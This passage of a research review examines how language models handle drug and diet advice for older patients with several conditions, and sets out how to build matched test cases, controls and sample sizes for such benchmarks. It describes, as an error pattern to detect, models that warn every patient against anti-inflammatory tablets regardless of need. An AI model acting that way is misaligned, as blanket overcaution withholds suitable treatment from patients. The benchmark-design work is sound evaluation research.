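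Some of the omissions may come from models misinterpreting the answer format. Llama 3.3 70B scored 79.6% on recommendations but 1.0% on alternatives. A model that recommends the right drug that often could probably name some substitutes too. It may have put them under the wrong heading or treated a second option as unnecessary.

The low unsafe rates also depend on an automated check. Three clinicians compared answers from Gemini and ATLAS in 40 cases, without knowing which system wrote each answer. A majority flagged two Gemini answers and one ATLAS answer as potentially unsafe. The automated check had found no unsafe ATLAS recommendations in either of the sets those cases came from, so it missed at least one answer that most of the clinicians flagged.

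### Why the fall has several possible causes

The first two test sets differ in much more than the number of diseases, including in their guidelines. The main American advice on diabetes and heart failure probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Lists of drugs unsuitable for older people are more specialised, and one of the Korean lists used for the third set dates from 2010.

The tasks also involve different kinds of decisions, since treatment guidelines mostly recommend drugs to start, while the Beers and STOPP/START lists mostly identify drugs to question. The single-disease task also limits the model to a set of candidate drugs. This may matter less because the standard instructions for the cases with several diseases also include a candidate list, but a short list with one obvious choice is easier than a long one.

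The cases may also differ in how much an answer must include. Every case with several diseases requires a recommendation, a drug to avoid, a caution, monitoring and an alternative. If some single-disease cases require less, a model has fewer ways to fail them.

Patients in both the second and third sets have several diseases, so the number of diseases is not what distinguishes the two sets. The third set uses different guidelines, withholds some of the facts and adds an interview, all at once. Even ATLAS fell from 92.0% on the second set to 23.7% on the third.

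Models can also score lower on sicker patients when no treatments conflict. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* asked 17 models to calculate an index that adds up points for a patient's serious diseases, using the diagnosis lists of 200 orthopaedic patients. Depending on the model, accuracy was between 34% and 79% overall, but between 34% and 56% in the sickest group. The models didn't have to choose any treatment, but sicker patients have more diagnoses to classify, which gives the models more chances to make a mistake.

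These models gave far fewer complete answers on one set than on another. Wang and colleagues did not match patients across the sets, so we cannot use their results to calculate an interaction contrast or tell how much of the difference comes from interactions.

### How ATLAS works, and what its 92% means

ATLAS stores guideline evidence as a graph, a network that links drugs to the diseases they treat, the conditions that make them unsafe, the monitoring they need and their safer substitutes. It handles a patient in five steps:

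1. It records the patient's diseases, current drugs, age-related risks and treatment goal. It treats anything the patient hasn't mentioned as unknown, not as absent.
2. It keeps the links that apply to this patient, drops those that don't, and marks those that depend on a missing fact.
3. It asks about the missing fact with the most serious possible consequences. If two are equally serious, it picks the one that affects more drug decisions.
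4. After each answer it updates the graph and checks again for conflicts and age-related risks. A reason to avoid a drug overrides a reason to recommend it.
5. Before it answers, it checks that every claim has evidence and that no conflict remains. If a check fails, it revises the plan.

In one GeriMedBench case, a 79-year-old needed pain relief. ATLAS asked about the kidneys, the stomach and heart failure. The first two answers gave reasons to avoid aspirin and other anti-inflammatories, and the third changed nothing. ATLAS recommended paracetamol, and its whole response matched the reference.

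ATLAS answers by following a fixed table of rules, which the team extracted from 117 practice runs on 39 separate cases. It does not call an external language model when it answers. Its score is therefore evidence about structured rules, not about how well GPT-5 or Gemini would do with the same support.

Access to guidelines may explain much of the gap. The reference answers come from guidelines, and ATLAS consults a graph of guideline relations, whereas the commercial models had to rely on memory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of guideline access from the rest of the design. The only language model with a search tool was Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024. Its score of 0% is weak evidence about newer models, especially since it had trouble with the alternatives part.

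The team also removed components of ATLAS one at a time. When the graph was no longer fitted to the patient, the all-parts score fell from 92.0% to 19.9%, and 51.7% of answers became unsafe. Without the final safety check, the score was 26.9%. ATLAS therefore depends on these components, but a language model with the same guidelines might not need them.

ATLAS's lead over Gemini was much smaller in other comparisons. On single diseases, it was 1.5 points. In GeriMedBench, ATLAS's questions uncovered most of the important hidden facts, but it made the changes those facts required only 44.2% of the time, compared with 43.2% for Gemini. The gap in clinicians' ratings was also smaller than the gap in the all-parts score. In the 20 cases they reviewed from the second set, clinicians rated clinical correctness at 4.45 out of 5 for ATLAS and 3.97 for Gemini.

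### An early study of ChatGPT and heart disease

In *ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in January and February 2024. They paired five heart and circulatory conditions (high blood pressure, atrial fibrillation, a previous heart attack, heart failure and high cholesterol) with five other diseases (diabetes, chronic kidney disease, end-stage kidney disease, COPD and asthma).

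For each of the 25 pairs, the researchers asked each model ten times for its top ten drugs for the heart condition. Five cardiologists in Taiwan classified every drug by majority vote. They rated 86.9% of GPT-4's suggestions and 85.1% of GPT-3.5's as first-choice drugs.

Most of the rejected drugs were poor choices but not contraindicated. The cardiologists classed 53 of GPT-4's 2,901 suggestions (1.8%) and 30 of GPT-3.5's 2,705 (1.1%) as contraindicated. Some of these were interaction errors. One was suggesting dabigatran, a blood thinner that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, for atrial fibrillation in a patient with end-stage kidney disease. Another was suggesting carvedilol, a beta blocker that can tighten the airways, for a patient with asthma and a previous heart attack.

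Hao and colleagues never asked about a heart condition alone, so their study can't show that performance deteriorated. They compared their result with a 98.87% approval rate from *Can large language models provide secondary reliable opinion on treatment options* (Iqbal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), in which dermatologists judged answers ChatGPT gave about skin diseases in April 2023. The two studies differ in specialty, date and judges. Five more prompts, one for each heart condition alone, would have supplied the missing comparison.

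Asking for ten drugs may also have lowered the scores. Some of these patients may have fewer than ten good options, and a model that has to list ten will add worse ones.

Nobody appears to have repeated this design on newer models. *ChatGPT in Public Cardiovascular Healthcare* reports that ChatGPT often failed to set the right priorities in patients with several diseases, but it studied diagnosis rather than the choice of drugs.

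### Conditions that agree and conditions that conflict

The cleanest comparison so far is *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues, 2026), which uses 76 invented cases written in the same format. Of these, 24 have a single condition, eight have two conditions whose dietary guidelines agree, 32 have two whose guidelines conflict, and 12 have three conditions. In October 2026, nine models each wrote a diet plan for every case in English and in Turkish.

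Each case had a checklist based on rules that a dietitian approved, and a panel of language models graded the plans against it. The dietitian graded 300 checklist items without seeing the panel's grades and agreed with the panel on 90% of them. The main score, coverage, is the share of the checklist that a plan satisfied, with half marks for partial answers and double weight for critical items.

Coverage did not fall as conditions were added. In English, average coverage across the nine models was 71% for one condition, 66% for two that agree, 71% for two that conflict, and 72% for three. The low figure for agreeing pairs is based on eight cases and is mainly due to the obesity items.

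A score that gave credit only for completing every checklist item would probably have produced a different result. Checklists averaged about six items for one condition and 17 for three. If a model got each item right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete 53% of the six-item lists but only 17% of the 17-item lists. A similar effect could account for part of the fall that Wang and colleagues found.

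Göz and colleagues also scored 60 items that stated how to resolve a particular conflict. The table shows the English results for the seven stronger models. The last column gives the share of all plans in which most graders saw a clinical hazard, such as potassium advice that ignored a patient's blood pressure drug.

| | Coverage (%) | Conflicts fully resolved (%) | Plans with a clinical hazard (%) |
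|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 | 89 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 80 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87 | 75 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86 | 64 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85 | 64 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 67 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 5 | 30.3 |

Models with similar coverage differed widely on conflicts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were five points apart on coverage and 25 apart on conflicts. An average over the whole checklist hides this, because only 60 of the 816 items are conflict items.

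The gap between the two columns makes conflicts look harder than they are, though, because conflict items earned no half marks. When only full marks count, the nine models together satisfied 48% of conflict items and 52% of ordinary items about what a plan should contain. Some conflict items also repeat an ordinary one. In a case of obesity with kidney disease, GPT-6 Luna set the protein correctly but failed both the energy item and a conflict item because it proposed 1,500 kilocalories a day, below the target range of 1,668 to 1,868.

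Kidney disease was again the main source of problems. It was present in 24 of the 76 cases but accounted for 97 of the 135 safety warnings about the six strongest models' plans. These warnings include energy and protein errors as well as clinical hazards.

The prompt included an instruction to consider all diagnoses, drugs and test results together, which a patient asking about a sore knee would not give. Diet advice also differs from prescribing, where one wrong drug can do serious harm within days. Still, these models are among the newest in any of these tests, and they did about as well overall on patients with three conditions as on patients with one.

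Length and the number of conditions can't explain every error. Hou and colleagues' medication questions were short, yet average accuracy fell from 63.6% on the ordinary questions to 45.1% on those with a changed fact. The models were right 57.7% of the time when the change made a warning apply, but 37.1% of the time when it made one no longer apply.

In 85.6% of the wrong answers about warnings that no longer applied, the model mentioned the fact that had changed. One question was about a 73-year-old man whose kidneys cleared 52 mL of blood a minute. The rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol only below 30 mL a minute. The medical model Lingshu-32B cited the man's figure and wrote that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose, but still chose tramadol.

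## Building test cases in which conditions and drugs interact

To calculate an interaction contrast, a researcher needs a model's error rates for patients with both conditions, with each condition alone, and with neither. None of the tests described so far gave a model the same patient in all four versions. Building a test that does takes five steps:

1. Choose combinations of conditions and drugs that are common, can cause serious harm and have firm evidence behind them.
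2. Write each case in four versions that differ only in the interacting facts.
3. Add control versions that rule out other explanations for the errors.
4. Hide some facts, so that the model has to ask for them.
5. Run a pilot, and use its error rates to work out how many cases the full test needs.

### Choosing the combinations

Health records show which conditions often occur together. *Comparison of the information provided by electronic health records data* found high blood pressure with arthritis or rheumatism in 32.9% of women aged 75 or over. In German insurance data, *Which chronic diseases and disease combinations are specific to multimorbidity* found that 12.1% of older people with multimorbidity had high blood pressure, a lipid disorder such as high cholesterol, and chronic low back pain. Rare combinations also occur: of the 15,180 possible sets of three among 46 conditions, 99%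 appeared in at least one patient.

The researcher can't judge how dangerous a combination of conditions is from how common it is, and so also has to consider the drugs these patients take. The table compares four candidates.

| Combination | How common | Possible harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure drugs with an anti-inflammatory for arthritis | Common | Kidney injury, worse heart failure | Firm |
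| An SSRI for depression with tramadol for pain | Common | Serotonin syndrome, which can kill | Weak on how often it happens |
| A statin for diabetes with ciclosporin for rheumatoid arthritis | Rare | Muscle damage | Firm |
| Ciprofloxacin for an infection in someone with myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease | Rare | Worse muscle weakness | Firm |

The heart failure case is the best place to start. The SSRI case is harder to score because experts may disagree about whether the patient should avoid tramadol or take it and watch for symptoms.

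A test should still include some rare dangers. *LABEL* (2026), the source of the ciprofloxacin example, reports that the texts models learn from cover a drug's dangers less well than its uses. A model may therefore miss a danger it never learned about, even if it reasons well about what it did learn. Testing only well-known dangers would not reveal these gaps. A test should also include patients with kidney disease, which accounted for most of the drug-disease interactions that Dumbreck and colleagues found.

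### One patient in four versions

The case of the 78-year-old with heart failure and a painful knee needs changes before it works as a test. NICE's osteoarthritis guideline recommends an anti-inflammatory gel as the first drug for a painful knee, and gels are safer overall than tablets, according to the review *Recent advances in the management of knee osteoarthritis*. So if the patient hasn't tried a gel, a model could pass by recommending one to every patient with a painful knee, without taking the heart failure into account.

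The test patient has therefore already tried exercises and a gel, without enough relief. NICE then tells clinicians to consider anti-inflammatory tablets at the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time, along with a drug to protect the stomach.

The patient's heart treatment also needs updating. So far the patient has taken an ACE inhibitor and a diuretic, but NICE's heart failure guideline now offers four kinds of drug to people whose heart pumps weakly: an ACE inhibitor, a beta blocker, an SGLT2 inhibitor, and a drug such as spironolactone. A model would be right to suggest the three missing drugs, but that suggestion would have nothing to do with the knee. The test patient therefore takes all four, plus the diuretic, at stable doses.

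Every version describes a 78-year-old who walks daily, has normal kidney tests and has never had a stomach ulcer. The patient asks whether to start, stop or change any medicine. Only two sentences differ, one about the knee and one about the heart.

| Version | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Neither condition | No medicine needed |
| Knee arthritis only | Keep exercising. A short course of anti-inflammatory tablets is reasonable, with a drug to protect the stomach |
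| Treated heart failure only | Keep taking the heart drugs, with regular blood tests for kidney function and potassium. Add nothing |
| Both | Keep exercising and taking the heart drugs. Avoid anti-inflammatory tablets, and ask a doctor about alternatives, such as a steroid injection in the knee or occasional paracetamol |

The answer for a patient with both conditions comes from several sources. NICE's arthritis guideline recommends considering other diseases and medicines before prescribing NSAID tablets, but that recommendation doesn't name heart failure. The Beers Criteria do name it, and *Current Trends in NSAID Prescribing for Osteoarthritis and Axial Spondyloarthritis* cites international arthritis guidance that rules out the tablets in cardiovascular disease unless strictly necessary. As an alternative, NICE suggests considering a steroid injection when other drugs are unsuitable,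 though the relief lasts only two to ten weeks. It advises against routine paracetamol but allows exceptions.

Each reference answer also needs a date and a country. The European Society of Cardiology published a new heart failure guideline in August 2026. According to Guideline Central (2026), the new guideline widened the category of "reduced" pumping to include people whose heart pushes out up to 50% of its blood with each beat. NICE still has a separate "mildly reduced" category, for which it says to "consider" the four drugs instead of "offer" them. The two guidelines could support different answers for a patient at 45%, so a test case can avoid the conflict by using a patient at 30%.

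Hou and colleagues show how to produce such versions in bulk. They turned each published safety rule into a record of the drug, the patients it applies to, the deciding fact, the recommended action and any exceptions. People checked every field against the source, and scripts then generated questions that kept the other details fixed wherever possible. Experts reviewed every question and initially agreed on whether it was valid 85.3% of the time, so cases built from explicit rules still need review. The researchers also showed the linked questions to the models separately, so that a model could not work out the answer by comparing them.

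### What each pattern of errors means

The four versions of one case form a family. Scoring each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0 gives a contrast for each family, and the average of these contrasts is the interaction contrast for the test.

| Versions answered wrongly | Contrast | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +1 | The model can treat each condition but misses the conflict |
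| Knee arthritis only | −1 | The model warns everyone against the tablets |
| Knee arthritis only, and both | 0 | The model doesn't know how to treat arthritis |
| Heart failure only, and both | 0 | The model mishandles the heart drugs, for example by stopping one |
| All four | 0 | The model misunderstands the question or the answer format |

An average contrast can hide opposite errors. If a model missed the conflict in half of the families and warned everyone in the other half, its average contrast would be zero, even though it made a mistake in every family. Hou and colleagues found both kinds of error in the same models, so this could easily happen. Along with the average, researchers should report how many families show each pattern.

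A single family of test cases proves little, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. Patterns in its answers are informative only across many families and repeated runs.

### Controls

Mentioning an extra disease can cause a model to make errors even when the disease has nothing to do with the answer. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added irrelevant statements to exam-style questions, including mentions of unrelated health conditions, and accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. A model could likewise fail the version with both conditions because the added condition distracted it.

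One control therefore replaces the heart failure with harmless conditions, such as glaucoma treated with latanoprost drops, hay fever treated with cetirizine, and eczema treated with a moisturiser. The correct answer stays the same as for knee arthritis only. A model that refuses the tablets in this case is either reacting to the number of conditions and drugs or warning about everything. A pharmacist should check that the added conditions and drugs are harmless. For example, the stomach drug given with ibuprofen can reduce the absorption of levothyroxine, a common thyroid drug, even though levothyroxine looks safe alongside ibuprofen itself.

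Another control adds a misleading detail, such as that the patient's husband takes ramipril for heart failure. This catches models that react to the words "heart failure" without checking who has it. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, built a similar test by adding sentences to MedQA questions, each pointing to a particular wrong option. When they blocked the sentence that seemed to mislead the model, accuracy rose by 17 to 23 percentage points in the three models they tested.

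The version with both conditions is naturally the longest, so the test also has to control for length. The simplest way is to add harmless conditions and drugs to the other three versions until all four have about the same number of words, diagnoses and drugs. A more thorough design uses a short and a long form of each version, eight in all. If the contrast is about the same in both forms, length does not explain it.

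Multiple-choice questions should have the same number of options in every version. *CLEAR* (2026) found that each additional wrong option lowered accuracy, even for strong models such as GPT-5.2.

When a model misses an interaction in a test case, a direct question, such as whether people with heart failure can safely take ibuprofen, shows whether the model lacks the knowledge or failed to use it. This question belongs in a separate conversation because it reveals the interaction that the model is supposed to notice in the case.

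The test itself also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which addresses a different problem, describes two checks that could be used here. The first compares cases that do not differ, to see whether the method wrongly reports a difference. A researcher could use four rewordings of the version with neither condition, which should give a contrast near zero. The second check uses a case with a known effect. If the researcher deletes the sentence about the heart from the version with both conditions but keeps its reference answer, most models should fail, and the contrast should rise sharply.

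### Facts the model has to ask for

To test whether a model asks for missing facts, the researcher can leave the heart failure and its drugs out of the opening message and have a second model, playing the patient, reveal them only when asked. GeriMedBench and CLIMB both hide facts this way.

The arthritis-only patient and the patient with both conditions now open with the same words. A model that simply recommends the tablets, or simply advises against them, will be right for one patient and wrong for the other. To be right for both, it has to ask a useful question or give conditional advice, such as "don't take these if you have heart failure or take blood pressure drugs". The researcher should decide in advance whether conditional advice is enough. It may not be enough for a patient who knows their medicines only as "water tablets".

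For each conversation, the researcher should record whether the model asked a question that could reveal the heart failure, whether the patient's reply revealed it, and whether the final advice took it into account. Running the same case again with every fact in the opening message shows how many errors come from not asking. The researcher should also limit the number of questions, since a real person might give up on a chatbot that asked 20 before answering.

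The simulated patient can introduce its own errors. For CLIMB, Kesmen and colleagues compared several models as the simulated patient and picked one that answered from the record without inventing symptoms or naming the diagnosis. They used it with every model under test, so differences between those models could not be due to the simulated patient.

### Covering many combinations with few patients

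Four versions of a case are enough to test one pair of conditions in one patient, but 20 conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Pairs tested in the same base patient can share versions, so testing every pair would take 211 versions per base patient: one with no condition, 20 with one and 190 with two. A model can answer all 211 in minutes, but preparing the reference answers would take much longer because experts have to agree on each one.

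Software testers also cannot try every combination of settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends choosing a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once, or every set of three or more if the budget allows. It reports that most software failures depend on only a few settings. One or two settings were enough to trigger 97% of failures in medical devices and 76% in a web browser. Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for language models, so a set of tests that covers every pair might still miss many failures.

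The same idea works for patients. A covering design is a list of equal-sized groups in which every pair (or every set of three) appears in at least one group. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and a patient with five conditions covers ten of them, so covering every pair takes at least 19 patients. The true minimum is slightly higher, because each condition has to appear with 19 others, four at a time, and so in at least five patients. That makes at least 100 appearances, which requires 20 patients with five conditions each. Gordon and Stinson list a design in *Coverings* with 21 patients for all pairs and one with 133 for all sets of three. The *La Jolla Coverings Repository* (2026) has ready-made designs for up to 99 conditions.

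The drawback is that a failure can't be traced to one pair. If a model gives bad advice to a patient with five conditions, any of the ten pairs could be responsible, as could a larger combination or the length of the case. Kuhn and colleagues suggest ruling out combinations that also appear in tests the software passed. That hardly helps here, because 21 patients contain only 210 pairs, so most of the 190 distinct pairs appear just once. The method also assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which is often untrue of language models. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) describes designs that can identify the faulty combination but must meet stricter requirements.

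A covering design is therefore best used as a first screen. When a model fails on a patient with five conditions, the researcher can break the case into 16 smaller ones: one with no condition, five with one and ten with two. For each pair of conditions, these include a case with neither, a case with each alone and a case with both. If the model gets all 16 right but repeatedly fails the full case, the cause is probably a combination of three or more conditions, or the amount of information in the case.

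The results also depend on how the researcher defines a condition. *M³-Test* (2026), which applied these methods to models that answer questions about images, points out that the choice of factors determines what the coverage guarantees. Suppose "kidney disease" is a single factor and the design pairs it with metformin in a patient with an eGFR of 50. The pair counts as covered, but the case doesn't test whether the model knows that the rule about metformin changes below 45 and again below 30. The researcher should treat eGFRs of 45 or above, 30 to 44, and below 30 as three separate values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) likewise requires testers to divide any continuous measure into a finite set of values.

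### How many cases are needed

An interaction contrast combines four error rates, so it is less certain than any one of them. With $n$ independent cases per version, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{e_0(1-e_0) + e_A(1-e_A) + e_B(1-e_B) + e_{AB}(1-e_{AB})}{n}}$$

If the model is 80% accurate in every version, each error rate is 0.2 and each term in the numerator is 0.16, so the standard error is $0.8/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 200 cases per version, that is

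$$1.96 \times \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. A contrast of 21 points, as in the earlier example, would stand out clearly, but one of 5 points would be lost in the noise. To narrow the margin to 5 points, the test needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.8}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 980$$

cases per version, or nearly 4,000 in total.

Matched cases can reduce this number. Some base patients are harder than others, perhaps because the question is awkwardly worded, and a model may then fail several versions of the same family. Such errors partly cancel out when the researcher calculates the contrast within each family. If the error rates are equal and the errors in any two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error becomes

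$$SE = 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

where $n$ is now the number of families. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 families give a margin of about 8 points instead of 11, and a margin of 5 points takes about 490 families, half as many as before.

The correlation may be much lower in practice. A model that warns everyone against the tablets will fail the arthritis-only version and pass the version with both conditions, so errors in those two versions could even be negatively correlated. Matching might then fail to narrow the margin of error, or even widen it. A pilot of perhaps 50 families would give a rough estimate of the correlation. Matching is still worthwhile because it ensures that the four groups of cases don't differ in age, wording or difficulty.

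The same principle applies when comparing two models. Miller (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024) recommends giving both models the same questions and calculating the difference between their scores on each one. Here, the researcher would subtract one model's contrast from the other's within each family.

Rewording the same few cases adds less information than the number of cases suggests. Suppose 200 families consist of 20 combinations with ten wordings each. If the contrasts for two wordings of the same combination have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 families give about as much information as 54 independent ones (200 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3). Repeated runs of the same case have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors can be more than three times as large once they account for repeated samples of the same question.

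Hou and colleagues did account for related questions, and they found an 18.5-point drop on questions with a changed fact, with an interval of 12.6 to 24.0. The interval is that wide even though they averaged over 28 models, because all the models answered the same 467 questions and testing more models does not make up for having too few cases.

### Where the cases come from

Researchers can take cases from real records, write them from guidelines, or merge the findings of several patients into one synthetic patient.

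| Source | Realism | Control | Privacy | Leakage into training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | High, including errors and gaps | Low | Needs permission and a secure system | Unlikely if the records stay private |
| Cases written from guidelines | Limited, often with one clear conflict | High | No patient data | The guidelines are probably in the data, and published cases may follow |
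| Merged synthetic patients | Depends on how well the findings fit together | High over which conditions occur, lower over details | Little risk if the source records are synthetic | Low for newly generated cases, though the source may be public |

Real records provide the best evidence of how a model performs on ordinary patients, and researchers can sample them to include known hazards, as Normand and colleagues did in the NHS study. But testing the same patient with and without a condition requires editing the record, which is hard to do cleanly. Deleting heart failure from the list of diagnoses leaves the heart drugs, test results and hospital visits behind, and a model could infer the disease from them. The secure systems that hold real records may also be unable to run the strongest models.

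Cases written from guidelines suit the four-version design best, because the researcher controls every fact. They are also easy to produce in large numbers. *RxSafeBench* (2025) has 1,063 cases in which a condition makes a drug unsafe and 1,380 in which two drugs conflict, all in simulated consultations. The best open model it tested, DeepSeek-R1, scored 59% on the condition cases and 38% on the drug-conflict cases. That model is old by December 2026 standards. The two groups also contain different cases, so the gap does not prove that drug interactions are harder.

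Clinicians can also write cases from experience. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), they wrote 30 realistic cases, each with at least one hazard involving a medicine, without using text from hospital records. Five junior doctors answered the same cases as the models, providing a human comparison that most of the earlier tests lack. But 30 cases are too few for precise results. A model that got 80% of them right would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, and the margin for a contrast would usually be wider.

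Merging patient records into a single test case makes it easy to vary the number of conditions, and a generator can supply new cases whenever the old ones become public. But the merged findings may not fit together as they would in a real person. For treatment questions, the drugs and doses have to fit too. Two records might each contain a prescription that is sensible for one disease but that a doctor would change for a patient with both.

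Leakage matters because a model that has seen a case and its answer may repeat the answer without working it out. Keeping some families unpublished helps, and so does inventing a drug. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the names of real treatments with nonsense words such as "blirbex", which a model can't have learned anything about. A test could state that blirbex relieves knee pain but is unsafe in heart failure, then present the four versions of the patient. A model that still recommends blirbex to the patient with both conditions has failed to apply a rule it was given. This doesn't test knowledge of real drugs' dangers, so the invented drug should supplement the ibuprofen case.

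These sources work best together. Test builders can use health records to find common combinations and guidelines to set the rules for the four-version families. They can then use a smaller set of real records to check whether the results hold for actual patients. If a model does well on the invented cases but poorly on real patients with the same combinations, the invented cases are probably too simple.

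## Scoring safety when several plans are acceptable

The four-version test needs a reference answer for every version. For the 78-year-old with heart failure and a painful knee, the guidance clearly advises against anti-inflammatory tablets, but clinicians may differ about whether to try a steroid injection or paracetamol instead. Patients with more diseases and drugs present more of these choices. A scoring rule has to accept every reasonable plan but still fail the dangerous ones.

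### How often clinicians agree

*Clinical relevance of potentially inappropriate medications and potential prescribing omissions* (Parodi López, Svensson and Wallerstedt, 2022) applied three published sets of criteria, including STOPP/START, to the records of 302 Swedish patients aged 65 or over. Two doctors found the same 1,010 possible prescribing problems, then separately judged whether each one mattered for that patient. They agreed that 15% mattered and that 52% did not, and they disagreed about the other 33%.

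Agreement on 67% sounds reasonable, but two people who usually say no will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two doctors' kappa was 0.26, which implies that they would have agreed on about 56% of the problems by chance alone. Parodi López and colleagues suggest that limited evidence explains part of the disagreement. For example, researchers have long disputed whether aspirin does more good than harm in people without cardiovascular disease.

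Pharmacists also disagree about which medication problems a patient has. Cox, Ashby and colleagues (2021), in *Precision of Medication Therapy Problem Identification and Classification*, gave the same 20 cases to 19 pharmacists in one US health system. Agreement on whether a specific problem was present was 78%, but the intraclass correlation, which runs from about 0 to 1, was 0.30. Together the pharmacists named 140 different problems, an average of at least seven per case, while each pharmacist named about two per case. A model scored against one pharmacist's list could lose points for naming a problem that another pharmacist had also found.

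Raters seem to agree more when they are trained or asked narrower questions. In *A Collaborative Medication Review Including Deprescribing for Older Patients*, three clinicians trained on two structured scoring tools reached kappas of at least 0.82 for 165 medicines. In *Safe Handover or Lost in Transition*, a family doctor and a geriatrician reached a kappa of 0.82 when they rated the importance of 48 recommendations. However, that kappa counted near misses as partial agreement, and hospital staff had already identified the problems. Both samples were small.

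The reviewer's profession may also matter. In the Dutch *Medication in older patients reviewed multiple ways (MORE) study*, a pharmacist's remarks covered an average of 1.8 of seven problem categories, compared with 0.9 for a geriatrician's.

Doctors accept far more recommendations than these figures suggest. In *Clinical pharmacist prescriber in primary care in Slovenia*, they accepted 387 of 446 proposals from pharmacists (87%). But a doctor may accept a sensible proposal they would not have made themselves, so acceptance rates overstate how often two clinicians would write the same plan. The rate was lower in *Hospital physicians’ and older patients’ agreement with individualised STOPP/START-based medication optimisation recommendations*, where overall agreement with 371 recommendations was about 61%.

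Acceptable plans also vary with what patients want. In *Deprescribing Decisions in Swiss Primary Care*, Weir, Vidonscky Lüthold and colleagues (2026) asked 65 older patients and their ten family doctors which of the patient's medicines they would stop or reduce. Patients named at least one medicine in 38% of cases and doctors in 35%. Patient and doctor both named one in only eight cases, about as many as expected by chance, and they chose the same medicine in only one. The doctors' most common reason for leaving medicines unchanged was that they believed the patient wanted to keep them. The study was small, and patients listed their medicines from memory, but it suggests that a clinician's plan poorly predicts what the patient would choose.

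### Reference answers that allow several plans

Test designers can handle this variation by having a panel sort possible actions into groups, instead of writing one ideal answer. For the 78-year-old, the groups might be:

| Group | Actions |
|---|---|
| Required | Avoid anti-inflammatory tablets, keep taking the heart drugs |
| Acceptable (any one is enough) | Ask a doctor about a steroid injection, or about occasional paracetamol |
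| Forbidden | Take ibuprofen or naproxen tablets, stop a heart drug without medical advice |
| Not scored | Try the gel again |

Panel members should rate each action independently before discussing it, so that the first speaker doesn't sway the rest. The panel should include people from different professions. A single reviewer, as in the NHS study, can't reveal which answers are matters of opinion. If the panel remains split on an action, it is fairest not to score it.

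The case should also state what the patient wants. If the 78-year-old refuses injections, a plan that relies on them is no longer acceptable. For a patient near the end of life who cares most about comfort, the panel may have to reconsider the required actions too.

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* scores safety separately from effectiveness, so otherwise thorough advice can't mask a dangerous recommendation. Its benchmark has 2,069 invented scenarios, some about older patients who take many drugs.

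### Grading the harm of each action

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues applied expert ratings on a much larger scale in *First, do NOHARM*, which they first published in December 2025. The results below come from the latest version, from mid-2026.

The 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, come from written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice and the specialist answers from the patient's record. Physicians changed details such as ages, test results and medicines so nobody could identify the patients.

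Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and physicians helped merge duplicates, leaving 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every option from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Judgement | Error | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | The model should recommend it | Leaving it out | Mild, moderate, severe |
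| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | The model should not recommend it | Recommending it | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it counted as moderate. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options, the three ratings fell within a three-point range, such as 7, 8 and 9. This measure of agreement is looser than kappa and excludes the uncertain options, where disagreement is most likely.

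The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

One harmful action concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction.

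These percentages describe the harm that could result if a clinician followed the advice to the letter and added nothing, not rates of actual injury. The grading was strict, so an action that an answer only implied often counted as an omission. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may leave implicit. The general models scored higher when prompts asked for a complete plan, so some omissions reflected how the models answered rather than gaps in medical knowledge.

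Doctors also leave things out of their plans. In a randomised study of 101 US physicians on the same cases, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but they often left out good advice it had given them. They also still scored below many AI systems working alone.

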